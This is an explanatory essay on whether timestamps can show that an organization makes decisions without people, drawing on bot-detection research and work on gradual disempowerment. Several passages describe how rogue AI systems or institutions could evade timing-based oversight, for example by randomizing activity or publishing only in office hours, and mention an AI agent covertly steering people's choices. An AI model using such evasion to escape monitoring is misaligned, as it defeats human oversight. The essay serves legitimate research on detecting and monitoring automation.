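# Activity timing as evidence that an organization runs without human decisions

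## What can timestamps tell an outsider about an organization?

Activity timing is the pattern of when a person, an account or an organization acts, such as the hours at which posts appear, the gaps between edits, or the delay between a question and its answer. People sleep, take weekends off and work in bursts, while many programs do not. Researchers use this difference as a clue when they look for automated accounts on social media and Wikipedia. Ministries, courts and companies also leave dated records of their actions, and an outsider might try to use these records to work out whether people still make the decisions.

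An imaginary national agency rules on disability benefit claims and posts every ruling on a public website, with the time. About thirty new rulings appear every hour, whether it is eleven on a Tuesday morning or three on a Sunday morning. A graph of rulings per hour over a month is therefore flat, whereas an ordinary office's would peak in the middle of each working day and fall almost to zero at weekends. The flat graph may suggest that no official decides these claims, but it doesn't prove it.

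But several arrangements would give the same flat line. Software may settle each claim and post the result at once. Officials may decide the claims between nine and five and put their rulings in a queue, from which a program releases one every two minutes, day and night. Or officials may work around the clock, in shifts or from offices in different time zones. An outsider has to work out which of these explanations the timing can exclude, either alone or combined with other facts.

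The hours of posting alone rule out only a single day shift whose members each publish a ruling as soon as they finish the case. An outsider could learn more from staffing figures. Thirty rulings an hour, around the clock, make 5,040 a week. If the agency's budget shows twenty case officers on forty-hour weeks, they have 800 hours between them, or about nine and a half minutes per claim, which is not long enough to read a thick medical file. That is a serious ground for suspicion, but it rests on the number of rulings and the size of the staff, and would be just as strong if every ruling appeared at noon.

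### Why anyone would check

The case for such a check comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that states and markets serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. States and markets also cannot run without human labour and thought, which gives people influence over them even when nobody exercises it deliberately. A benefits office, for example, needs clerks, who use discretion and can refuse an order. If AI systems take over the clerks' work, the office may run better, but this second kind of influence disappears. No system has to seize power, and each replacement can look sensible to whoever makes it. Round-the-clock operation is part of the attraction, since the paper lists the limited working hours of human administrators among the reasons why states will automate.

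*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is one sustained critique of the scenario, but the case for a check requires only that some governments or citizens will want to limit how much an institution hands over to AI, and that some institutions will gain by ignoring the limit. Kulveit and colleagues propose such limits, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They expect the limits to work mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps to it while others do not may fall behind. States that agreed to restrict delegation would therefore each have reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

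The shift away from human decisions may not involve a single dramatic breach that an outsider could detect. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organizations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. An agency might let software reject incomplete forms this year, approve simple claims next year and settle hard ones the year after, without announcing any of these changes.

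Some limits on delegation are already in force within individual countries. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), requires federal institutions to have a human make the final decision when a system falls into one of the two highest impact levels. A Canadian who suspects a department of breaking that rule can't watch its decisions being made, just as a state can't watch those of a treaty partner it suspects.

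Research on verifying international AI agreements has mostly not addressed who makes decisions inside an institution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, covers locating the computers used for AI, confirming that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that evaluations of models are authentic. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes a distinction that also applies here. The International Atomic Energy Agency separates whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. Suppose the benefits agency declares that software settled 400 of last month's rulings. An inspector has to find out whether software did settle those 400, and also whether it settled any others. If timing evidence helps at all, it helps with the second task, because it might point to automation that the agency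 left off its list.

### Execution, review and decision-making

"Handing work over to AI" can mean several things, some easier to see than others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes the handover of execution, review and decision-making. At an AI company, execution means work such as writing research code, review means checking what AI agents do, and decision-making means choosing research directions and authorizing consequential steps such as releasing a model. At the benefits agency, software has taken over execution when it drafts rulings, review when it checks the drafts against the law, and decision-making when it alone determines whether the claimant gets the money.

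Pistillo and colleagues cite figures for the first two parts, though the companies themselves supply them. AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. On the public evidence, companies have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the broad directions and have the final say on consequential steps. The closest figure for decision-making is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. People still supervise that work and approve its output, so the figure does not measure the share of decisions that software makes.

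Execution leaves a product that outsiders can count, such as lines of code or drafted pages, and review leaves flags and logs, at least internally. A decision may leave only a signature, which looks the same whether the signer studied the file for an hour or never opened it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal authorization by a human may not amount to a human decision. They cite a trial in which participants made the choices themselves, but 86% of the time chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which likewise holds that a person's mere presence in the process does not make their involvement meaningful. Outsiders also rely largely on what companies volunteer, and Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose sporadically, each using its own metrics.

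An outsider would want to detect delegated decisions, which are those an automated system settles without a person weighing the case. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides whether to lend after an algorithm has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. If the employee considers that assessment alongside the rest of the file, a person has weighed the case and the decision is only partly automated. If the employee approves every applicant above a threshold without looking further, the decision is delegated and the employee's sign-off is nominal approval. It is still delegated if a manager chose the threshold beforehand, because the manager did not weigh this customer's case.

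Any test based on timing has trouble with nominal approval, where a person approves decisions without really making them. The bank employee who clicks the button arrives at nine, breaks for lunch and goes home at half past five, so the approvals follow human working hours.

### The raw material and the four signals

A timestamp records when an action happened, for instance "14 March, 02:14" beside a ruling, but that action may not be the decision itself. For example, *FairMon* (2026), a tool for monitoring the fairness of algorithms, takes as input moderation records that each have an application date and a separate creation date. The tool computes the delay between them in days. An analyst who treated the creation date as the time of the decision could be off by the entire delay.

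Timestamps also differ in precision. Greece requires its ministries, municipalities and public agencies to publish their administrative decisions on a platform called Diavgeia, which holds more than 71 million of them. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million from 2021, including 16,385 from the national social security institution. The platform's structured data includes a decision date, but a date without an hour can only show that a decision was made on a Sunday, for example, not that it was made at three in the morning.

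An analyst can use a series of timestamps to compute the inter-event interval, the time between two consecutive actions of the same account or organization. Rulings at 02:14 and 02:16, for example, have an interval of two minutes. The analyst can also look for a circadian rhythm, the daily rise and fall of activity that follows sleep and working hours, as when an office's emails increase at ten in the morning and taper off by seven in the evening. A scheduler, a program that triggers actions at set times, can hide that rhythm or create a false one. If a scheduler releases the agency's queued rulings every two minutes, their timestamps will be evenly spaced even if officials deliberated over the decisions for a week.

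Tests of automation draw on four signals.

- Hours of activity: whether the actions thin out at night, at weekends and on public holidays. The benefits agency's flat line belongs here.
- Regularity of intervals. A program set to act every two minutes leaves intervals that barely vary, while a person's run from seconds to days.
- Bursts, meaning clusters of actions with long silences between them. An official who clears eleven files before lunch and then sits in meetings until the next morning produces one, but so does a program that empties a full queue.
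- Speed of response, which requires knowing when the request came in as well as when the answer went out. A reasoned ruling four seconds after the claim arrives leaves no time for anyone to have read the claim.

Only the last of these, response time, bears at all directly on whether a person considered the case. A very fast answer rules out that a person read the case, but a slow one may mean either that an official thought hard or that the file waited in a queue for three weeks before software decided it in a second.

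*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could use open sources to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Its framework includes timing. For example, a data backup is normal in business hours, but the same authorized backup to an external server at 03:00 should raise an alarm. The three experts who assessed that part of the framework all doubted that timing could serve as a primary sign. One described a long contest in which attackers learned to randomize their timing after defenders learned to look for regular intervals. Another expected a rogue system to work during the day and pause overnight. The third thought that timing might reveal nothing even without deception, because an agent with no deadline could split a large task into ordinary steps and carry them out at an ordinary pace. The paper therefore rates continuous or inhumanly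 fast activity as a low-value trace, though it may still expose unsophisticated systems. An organization could hide delegation more easily than a rogue agent could hide its activity, because the organization controls its own publication system and can hold its rulings until morning.

Another obstacle is the lack of ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts or decisions were automated. An inspector could get it by spending a month in the agency's office and seeing which files anybody opened. The *FairMon* records include a field for whether the decision was automated, but this is a declaration that someone would have to check before using it to score a test.

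In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) studied 50,895 wallets that had each launched at least fifteen cryptocurrency tokens on a platform called Pump.fun. They measured the median interval between a wallet's launches, how evenly the launches were spread over the hours of the day, the share that fell on weekends, and the largest number in a single day. These measures cover most of the list above but leave out speed of response, because a launch doesn't respond to a request. A blockchain identifies wallets but not who operates them, so Long and Huang could not learn which wallets belonged to programs, and they describe behaviour only as "automation-consistent". The benefits agency's flat line is likewise consistent with software making the decisions, but nobody can say how often such a line comes from software until someone has looked inside enough agencies that produce one.

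## What does human timing look like?

Every test for automation compares an account's timing with that of people, so it depends on a good description of how people normally time their activity. Much of that description comes from Wikipedia, whose public logs record the time of every edit.

### The daily curve

In *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity*, Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2011) calculated what share of edits fell in each hour of the day for 34 language editions, using the local time of the country most associated with each language. In most editions, people edit least at about six in the morning. Activity rises quickly until noon, then slowly until about nine in the evening, and falls during the night. The late peak makes sense for volunteers, who can write after work, whereas officials who decide benefit claims would have gone home by then.

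Yasseri and colleagues call the difference between the busiest and quietest hours the "sleep depth". It is greatest for the Italian edition (5.6), whose editors mostly live in one time zone, and smallest for the simplified English edition (2.3), whose editors live all over the world. A flat line would have a sleep depth of zero, and none of the 34 editions comes close to that. The imaginary benefits agency's line is therefore flatter than even the simplified English edition's.

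The same curve can help locate people. Yasseri and colleagues averaged the ten editions whose activity dropped most overnight into a standard curve, shifted copies of it to represent different time zones, and looked for the mixture of copies that best matched a given edition. They estimated that about half of the edits to the English edition came from North America, which was less than they expected, and that about 45% of the edits to the Persian edition came from Iran. The method can't separate neighbouring time zones or tell north from south. It also assumes that every editor sleeps, so a program that edits around the clock would look like extra people in other time zones.

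That assumption matters here because Yasseri and colleagues counted every edit and describe no step for removing bots. They found that edits by unregistered users, whom they could locate by internet address, fall further at night than total edits do in most editions. They attribute this to the fact that only very committed editors work through the night, and such people register. Bots with registered accounts would also raise the night-time count, so the published curve may understate how far human editing falls at night.

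In *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages*, Villamil Carrillo and Gandica (2026) removed every account with "bot" in its name, then studied eleven editions from roughly 2001 to 2010. Daily rhythms remained, but they varied considerably between editions. The Japanese edition has one peak, at nine or ten in the evening, every day of the week. The Vietnamese edition has three, at about nine in the morning, three in the afternoon and nine at night. Spanish and Portuguese editors are more active on weekdays, while French editors are busiest on Sundays. In the Arabic and Persian editions, as Yasseri and colleagues found, Friday is part of the busy weekend. An analyst who expects every group of people to be quiet on Sundays will therefore be wrong about some of them.

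A curve for a whole edition doesn't show whether each person in it keeps a steady rhythm. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica cite earlier research on calls, text messages and emails that found persistent peculiarities in individuals' daily cycles. Wikipedia's administrators also compare the active hours of two accounts to see whether one person runs both, though Yasseri and colleagues describe this as a side tool. *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (Manzoor, Kwak and Kalnis, 2015) plots the posts of the twelve most active users in a large sample from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. Most fell silent during the same hours every day, but a few posted throughout the day. The researchers treated all of these accounts as human, and nobody had checked whether those few were people with unusual habits, shared accounts or programs.

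### Measuring bursts

The daily curve doesn't show how actions follow one another. Two accounts might each post seven times between noon and six, one every hour and the other in a flurry followed by a long silence. *Burstiness and memory in complex systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) proposed a single number to tell such patterns apart.

The calculation starts with the inter-event intervals. Let m be their mean and σ their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. Dividing σ by m gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), and the burstiness B follows from it:

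B = (σ − m) / (σ + m) = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1)

If all intervals are equal, σ is 0 and B is −1. If events occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate, σ equals m and B is 0. As the intervals become more uneven, B approaches 1. Multiplying every interval by ten multiplies both σ and m by ten and leaves B unchanged, so an analyst can compare a slow account with a fast one.

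Here are two invented series of six intervals, each covering six hours.

| | Clock-like | Bursty |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (minutes) | 58, 60, 62, 60, 58, 62 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 348 |
| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 128.8 |
| CoV | 0.03 | 2.15 |
| B | −0.95 | 0.36 |

Goh and Barabási found high values of B for emails, phone calls, library loans and print jobs. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) gives a B of about 0.91 for one English Wikipedia editor with 1.1 million edits. But B measures only the pattern of timing, not its cause. Earthquakes are also bursty, while healthy human heartbeats have a B of about −0.69, well towards the clock-like end.

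Goh and Barabási warn that B can be 0 even for intervals that are not memoryless, because many different distributions have a standard deviation equal to their mean. B also doesn't depend on the order of the intervals. The intervals 1, 1, 1, 60, 60, 60 have the same B as 1, 60, 1, 60, 1, 60, although the first series is a flurry followed by a slow stretch and the second alternates. Goh and Barabási therefore add the memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each interval and the next. They found it to be small or negligible in human activity, so most of the burstiness comes from the mix of long and short intervals rather than their order.

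### Why short records mislead

The bursty series in the table has six actions in twelve minutes and then nothing for almost six hours. It is hard to imagine a burstier series, yet this one scores only 0.36 on a scale that supposedly goes up to 1.

*Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (Kim and Jo, 2016) shows that the number of intervals limits how high B can be. With n intervals, the CoV cannot exceed √(n − 1), which it reaches when one interval takes up all the time and the others are zero. For six intervals the limit is 2.24, so B cannot exceed about 0.38. The maximum B is 0.5 for ten intervals, 0.82 for a hundred and 0.94 for a thousand. The expected B for random timing also falls slightly below zero, to about −1/(2n).

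An analyst who ranks accounts by B will therefore tend to rate the busy ones as burstier just because they have longer records. Kim and Jo saw this in about 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts, where B had a clear upper limit for accounts with few tweets. Their corrected measure, which they call A, uses the same CoV, written r here, but takes n into account:

A = (√(n+1) · r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) · r + √(n−1))

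Kim and Jo chose the formula so that A is −1 for perfectly regular timing, 0 for random timing and 1 for the burstiest series possible with n intervals. The bursty example now scores 0.95 instead of 0.36, while the clock-like one barely changes, from −0.95 to −0.96. They derived the formula for a record that wraps around, so that the time after the last event joins the time before the first. They left the more usual case, in which an analyst discards those two end intervals, for later work, so the corrected scores here are approximations.

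The correction repairs the scale, but it can't supply information that a short record lacks. Suppose the analyst stopped watching the bursty account after its sixth action and saw only the intervals 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2. B would be −0.40 and the corrected measure −0.44, both on the regular side. The same account would look bursty or fairly regular depending on whether the record included one long silence.

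### Why people act in bursts

Every night, people stop sending email for more than ten hours. If they sent emails at random, averaging one an hour, a gap that long would follow only about one email in 22,000. Researchers say that such intervals have a heavy tail, meaning that very long ones are far more common than random timing would produce. In email, the tail roughly follows a power law with exponent 1, under which intervals of ten to a hundred minutes are about as common as intervals of one to ten minutes. Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail.

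Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), attributes the heavy tail to the way people choose what to do next. In his model, a person has a to-do list of fixed length, and each task has a random priority. At every step the person does the highest-priority task and replaces it with a new one. High-priority tasks get done almost at once, but a low-priority task may wait a very long time because new tasks keep overtaking it. In simulations, the waiting times follow a power law with exponent 1, even when the list has only two tasks. The heavy tail disappears if the person picks tasks at random. It also disappears if the person does them in order of arrival, as long as no single task can take extremely long. As evidence, Barabási shows data from one email user, whose intervals between emails and delays in replying both have an exponent of about 1.

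One problem with this explanation is that the model describes how long a task waits, while B and the other timing measures describe the gaps between actions. Goh and Barabási say that placing such models on their chart of burstiness would not be meaningful. In the model, a person completes exactly one task per step, so the timestamps of all the tasks together would be perfectly regular. Bursts could appear only in the record of one kind of task, such as email, when it competes with the person's other tasks.

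Nothing in the model requires a human, either. Software that picks cases from a queue by priority would produce the same uneven waits. An office that handles claims strictly in order of arrival would not produce the heavy tail, even if people decided every claim.

Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, explain the heavy tail without assuming that people prioritize tasks. In their model, a person's chance of starting to write emails varies with the hour and the day of the week. Once the person starts, they write a run of several more emails in quick succession, and then their chance of starting again follows the same daily and weekly pattern. Within a run, timing is memoryless. The short intervals come from these runs and the long ones from nights and weekends, and their combined distribution resembles a power law.

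They tested this on 83 days of email from a European university, using the 394 accounts that had enough data and probably did not belong to spammers or mailing lists. If they were right, a plain power law would predict too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours between emails, the time from one working day to the next, and it did. At the 5% significance level, they could reject the power law for 344 of the 394 accounts and their own model for only one.

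That is strong evidence against a plain power law, but weaker evidence that priorities play no part. Even a correct model should fail a 5% test for about twenty of 394 users by chance. Failing for only one may mean that the model is flexible enough to fit almost anything, since it takes its daily curve, weekly curve and numbers of emails per run from each user's own record. Malmgren and colleagues also accept that priorities combined with daily cycles might fit equally well, but they prefer their explanation because it is simpler. A follow-up, *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (Anteneodo, Malmgren and Chialvo, 2009), found that the same model also reproduced correlations between intervals, though it still described the origin of the heavy tails as controversial.

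Phone records suggest that daily and other cycles explain only part of the burstiness. Yasseri and colleagues cite work by Jo, Karsai, Kertész and Kaski on mobile phone calls and texts to support this view. The Weibo data are compatible with it, because Manzoor and colleagues found that the intervals between posts follow a power law with visible departures every 24 hours, so the daily cycle appears on top of a broader pattern. Karsai and Jo's review still presents the two explanations side by side, along with a third in which each action temporarily makes another more likely.

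### Why the cause matters

An automation detector might check whether an account goes quiet at night and whether the intervals between its actions are bursty, with many short gaps and a few long ones. If the quiet nights cause the burstiness, passing the second check adds little evidence that the account belongs to a person.

A simple program can pass the tests for night-time silence and burstiness just by following a list of office hours. Suppose it posts one ruling every hour, on the hour, from nine in the morning to five in the afternoon, Monday to Friday. Its posts are evenly spaced within each day, but over a full week it leaves forty intervals of one hour, four of sixteen hours and one of sixty-four. The CoV is 2.7 and B is 0.46, which is higher than the score of the bursty series above.

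The overlap between night-time silence and a high B can greatly affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose that each is ten times as probable from a person as from a program. An analyst may multiply these likelihood ratios to get 100 only if, among accounts that are all silent at night, a high B is still ten times as probable from a person. If every account that is silent at night has a high B, the combined ratio is still 10. The true ratio is probably between 10 and 100, because cycles seem to explain much of the burstiness but not all of it. An analyst can reduce the overlap by measuring B only within the active part of the day, where the office-hours program scores −1.

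### Finding sessions

The analyst needs a way to decide where one active stretch ends and the next begins. For years, web analysts mostly used a cut-off of 30 minutes without activity, which goes back to a 1995 study of how people browsed the web. In *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014), Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues looked for a cut-off in the activity data instead.

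Halfaker and colleagues computed the intervals between each user's actions and plotted how often each length occurred, using a logarithmic scale so that both minutes and days are easy to see. For most kinds of activity, the plot has two humps, one at around a minute and one at around a day. The first represents pauses within a session, and the second represents absences between sessions. They fitted a bell curve to each hump and set the boundary between pauses and absences at the length where an interval is equally likely to belong to either hump.

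| Activity | Boundary (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Reading Wikipedia and its sister sites (app, desktop, mobile site) | 29, 46, 50 |
| Editing Wikipedia | 80 |
| Editing OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map | 101 |
| Searching the web with AOL | 115 |
| Looking up cycling routes | 89 |
| Rating films, searching for films (MovieLens) | 33, 52 |
| Playing League of Legends, an online game | 14 |
| Answering, asking questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 91, 335 |

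Halfaker and colleagues recommend one hour as a rule-of-thumb cutoff between sessions, after checking that the plot has a valley. In the bursty series from earlier, this rule puts the first six actions in one session and the seventh, after 348 minutes, in another. For Wikipedia edits, the fitted curves assign 83% of intervals to the within-session hump, where the typical pause is just under two minutes. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap also have a small third hump at about two and a half months, which Halfaker and colleagues attribute to volunteers taking long breaks from the project.

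Some of this regularity comes from the way Halfaker and colleagues prepared the data. They found a sharp spike at exactly 18 minutes in the views of Wikimedia's mobile site, attributed it to a few users, probably automated, and removed those users. On OpenStreetMap, more than three quarters of the saved changes came less than five seconds after the previous one. The researchers assumed these were bulk imports and filtered them out. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the researchers partly used timing to decide which records were human. A detector tested against this baseline would look better than it is, because the most machine-like records would already be missing.

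The systems people use can also affect the timing of their activity. League of Legends players wait about five minutes to be matched with opponents, so very short gaps between games are rare, even when players want to start again immediately.

Stack Overflow fits worst. Its plots have no clear valley, and the curve-fitting procedure did not converge. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that a good question or answer takes so long to write that people rarely post more than one in a sitting. A reasoned ruling on a disability claim is more like a Stack Overflow answer than a quick correction to Wikipedia. If an official spent two hours on each file, the one-hour rule would count every ruling as its own session. B could not then be measured within sessions, because a session with one ruling contains no intervals.

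## How do social-media bot detectors use timing, and how reliable are they?

Researchers developed most of their timing tests on Twitter, now called X, between about 2010 and 2023. Twitter recorded each post's time to the second and let outsiders download posts in bulk. It also had many bots, or accounts run by software. Some announced earthquakes or repeated headlines, while others sold retweets, meaning reposts of a customer's message. The tests detect different traces of automation, so one may catch a bot that another misses.

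### Minutes and seconds

People rarely care whether they post at 14:07 or 14:52. Over a few hundred posts, the minutes and seconds in a person's timestamps should therefore be spread about evenly, even if the person posts only in the evening. Many programs run on schedulers and post at the same minutes of every hour. Zhang and Paxson built a test on this difference in 2011, and *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) sets out the calculation, an ordinary chi-square test.

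The analyst divides the hour into equal bins and counts the posts in each. If O is the observed count in a bin and E is the count that a perfectly even spread would give, the score is the following sum over all bins:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The three invented accounts below have each posted 60 times. With six ten-minute bins, E is 10.

| Account | Posts in each ten-minute bin | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 12, 8, 11, 9, 7, 13 | 2.8 |
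| Program that posts on the hour | 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 300 |
| Program that posts every ten minutes | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

If posts fell at random, the score would average 5, and about 73% of accounts would score above 2.8, so the person's score is unremarkable. Chance could not plausibly produce a score of 300. The program that posts every ten minutes scores 0 because its posts fall equally into all six bins. With sixty one-minute bins, its posts would fall into only six of them and it would score 540, compared with an average of about 59 for random posting. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* notes that the result depends on the choice of bins. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) treats both extremely even and extremely uneven patterns as signs of automation.

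This test can catch bots that are active at the same hours as people. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops tools against internet censorship, the 2013 paper *Five Incidents, One Theme* examined spam campaigns meant to drown out political protest on Twitter. In campaigns in Russia and Mexico, the spam was heaviest at the same hours as legitimate traffic, but it also spiked at five minutes past the hour in Russia and fifteen minutes past in Mexico. Burstiness partly results from quiet nights, so an analyst has better reason to treat these spikes as separate evidence from the hours of activity than to treat burstiness that way.

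Still, the test detects schedulers, which people use too. *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics* (Pozzana and Ferrara, 2018) found that intervals of exactly 10, 15 or 30 minutes were unusually common among both bots and people, though much more so among bots. Either some of the supposed people were bots, or some people were using scheduling tools. The imaginary benefits agency would fail the test if it released its officials' rulings from a queue every two minutes. A program can also easily pass the test by waiting a random time of up to an hour before each post.

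### Entropy and the bots that learned to vary

Another group of tests measures how predictable the intervals between posts are. The analyst sorts the intervals into bins by length, finds the share p of intervals in each bin, and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0 bits if every interval falls into the same bin and 3 bits if the intervals are spread equally over eight bins. Low entropy suggests a scheduler. Like the burstiness score B, this simple form of entropy does not depend on the order of the intervals.

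*Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that used entropy to help sort accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", automated accounts that a person also tends. *Broker Bots* (Mittal, 2014) describes that system's data as about 6,000 accounts that people had labelled. The system also used clues such as the posting device, the share of posts with links, and the ratio of followers to accounts followed, so its overall accuracy is little evidence of how well timing would work alone.

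Bot makers could respond by adding random delays, which raises the entropy but makes the timing roughly memoryless, whereas people post in bursts. *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman, 2018) credits later work by Gianvecchio and colleagues with showing that bots that post at random times are easy to detect. Bot makers can instead draw the delays from a heavy-tailed distribution, and Pozzana and Ferrara say that the most sophisticated bots do this to avoid detection. In their data, the intervals of both bots and people had long tails.

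Some bots show human timing without being designed to. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman note that a bot retweeting people reproduces their daily rhythm with a lag, because it has nothing to repeat while they sleep. Decision software could pick up a rhythm in the same way. If the benefits agency's software settled each claim on arrival, and claimants mostly filed during the day, it would issue fewer rulings at night.

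Other bots are irregular because of the job they do. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (2017) describes a large group of accounts that posted fewer than five tweets each on average, nearly all within two minutes of the account's creation, and then went silent for good. The researchers defined the group as accounts that posted only in their first hour, so its burstiness isn't evidence of how bots usually behave, but it shows that automated accounts can produce a burst followed by a long silence. So few tweets also leave far too few intervals for a meaningful entropy or chi-square score.

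### Hours of the day, in whose time zone?

Discover Magazine's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* quotes research that used timing to separate personal accounts, bots and managed accounts, which teams run for companies or celebrities. Personal accounts grew busier through the day and peaked at 9 p.m. Managed accounts posted more between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with a dip at noon that the researchers attributed to lunch. Long intervals between posts also followed a different pattern in personal accounts than in managed accounts and bots. An organization whose staff write every post may therefore fail a test built around individual people.

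*BotShape* (Wu, Ye and Mou, 2023) reports a much stranger daily curve. In its Twitter data, genuine users are busiest at 5 a.m. and quietest at around 11 a.m., while bots are busiest at 5 p.m. and quietest at 6 a.m. Few groups of people keep such hours, so the explanation is probably the time zone. Twitter supplied timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In winter, 5 a.m. UTC is 9 p.m. in California and midnight in New York, and 11 a.m. UTC is 3 a.m. in California and 6 a.m. in New York. The genuine users' curve would then fit Americans with ordinary habits. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't name a time zone. If it is right, a classifier that relied on these hours would partly learn where the accounts were located, and would do badly at telling bots from people in the same country.

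Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.52% for their full system, which also uses patterns in how many posts an account makes in the weeks and months after registration. But their largest collection of labelled accounts contained 9,263 bots and 1,083 genuine users, so labelling every account in it a bot would be about 89.5% accurate. One of their classifiers scored 89.54% when given only basic account information, which suggests that it did little more than label every account a bot.

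They also randomly assigned 70% of the accounts to training and 30% to testing, so both sets presumably included bots from the same few campaigns. Many of these bots posted less or stopped after about six months. A classifier could learn this pattern in training and recognize it in the test, but the pattern might not help it detect bots from a new campaign, which could run for two years.

### How people change during a session

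Pozzana and Ferrara tested whether people's behaviour, unlike bots', changes over a session. They collected more than 16 million tweets about the 2017 French presidential election and started a new session whenever an account had been silent for an hour. They compared sessions of 20 to 25 posts. As a session went on, people retweeted, replied and mentioned others more often, and their own posts became shorter. The bots showed no clear trend in any of these measures. Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that people tire, and that what they read draws them into conversations.

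An outsider could learn something from this approach that the hours of activity don't show, because it measures how work affects the worker. An official who decides forty simple claims in a day might write shorter reasons by late afternoon. An outsider could still see that decline if a scheduler released the rulings overnight in their original order.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than it first appears, partly because there were only 1,500 bot sessions, compared with about 13,000 human sessions. If individual sessions vary equally in both groups, random noise in the bots' averages is about three times as large, which makes a small trend among bots harder to see. The labels came from Botometer, a tool that scores accounts from 0 (human) to 1 (bot) using more than a thousand features. Botometer does not use sessions, so the result isn't simply circular, but the tool does use content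 and timing and may have given some accounts high scores because they behaved monotonously.

Pozzana and Ferrara also trained classifiers on a different dataset, in which people had labelled the accounts. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random bot tweet as more bot-like than a random human tweet. Adding information about sessions raised the AUC of their best classifiers from 83% to 97%, but these figures come from the full dataset, including the tweets used for training. On tweets held back from training, the classifiers with session information averaged between 81% and 86%. Pozzana and Ferrara give no such figures for the classifiers without it, so the gain on new data is unknown.

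### Accounts that act together

A bot maker may give every account believable timing and then send them all the same order at once. DeBot, a detector by Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, searches for accounts that act at roughly the same time. Two unconnected accounts that each post twenty times a day at random moments will post within five seconds of each other about once every three weeks. If two accounts do so ten times in one day, it is almost certainly not by chance, although both might be reacting to the same football match.

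RTbust, a detector by Mazza and colleagues, uses the delay between a post and its retweets. According to *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022), Mazza and colleagues treat a spread of delays centred on about 100 minutes as normal, because people come across posts some time after they appear. They treat retweets within seconds as suspicious.

Elmas and colleagues could check such assumptions against unusually good ground truth. Another researcher, Golbeck, had written deliberately dull posts from an account with no followers and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each, so any account that retweeted them was almost certainly doing so for money. Elmas and colleagues studied 862 of these accounts that Twitter had not suspended and compared them with accounts that earlier researchers had labelled human.

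| | Purchased bots | Accounts labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between an account's retweets, averaged over accounts | 69 minutes | 253 minutes |
| Posts on an account's busiest day, on average | 40 | 60 |
| Accounts that ever posted at least 50 times in a day | 16% | 42% |
| Retweets made within a minute of the original post | 1.25% | 4% |
| Average gap between successive retweets of the same post | 3.4 seconds | 1,469 seconds |

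Examined individually, the bots do not look unusually active. A threshold of 50 posts a day, which earlier researchers treated as a sign of automation, would flag a far larger share of the people than of the bots. People were also more likely than bots to retweet something within a minute, contrary to the assumption in RTbust. The bots can be detected only when an analyst compares all the accounts that retweeted a paid post, because the bots retweet it within seconds of one another.

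The comparison covered bots from only a few vendors, and other bots may space out their retweets. An analyst also has to find a post that the group retweeted. An agency that publishes under one name may have no second account to compare. Synchrony could matter if ten regional offices claimed to decide cases independently but always published within seconds of each other, although a shared publication system would produce the same pattern.

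### When the record covers only a few days

Mittal tested timing as a way to detect bots during five disasters and attacks, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. For each event, Mittal took the 200 accounts that posted most about it and asked three annotators whether each was a bot. Mittal kept only the accounts on which all three agreed, which left 377 bots and 115 people of the original 1,000 accounts.

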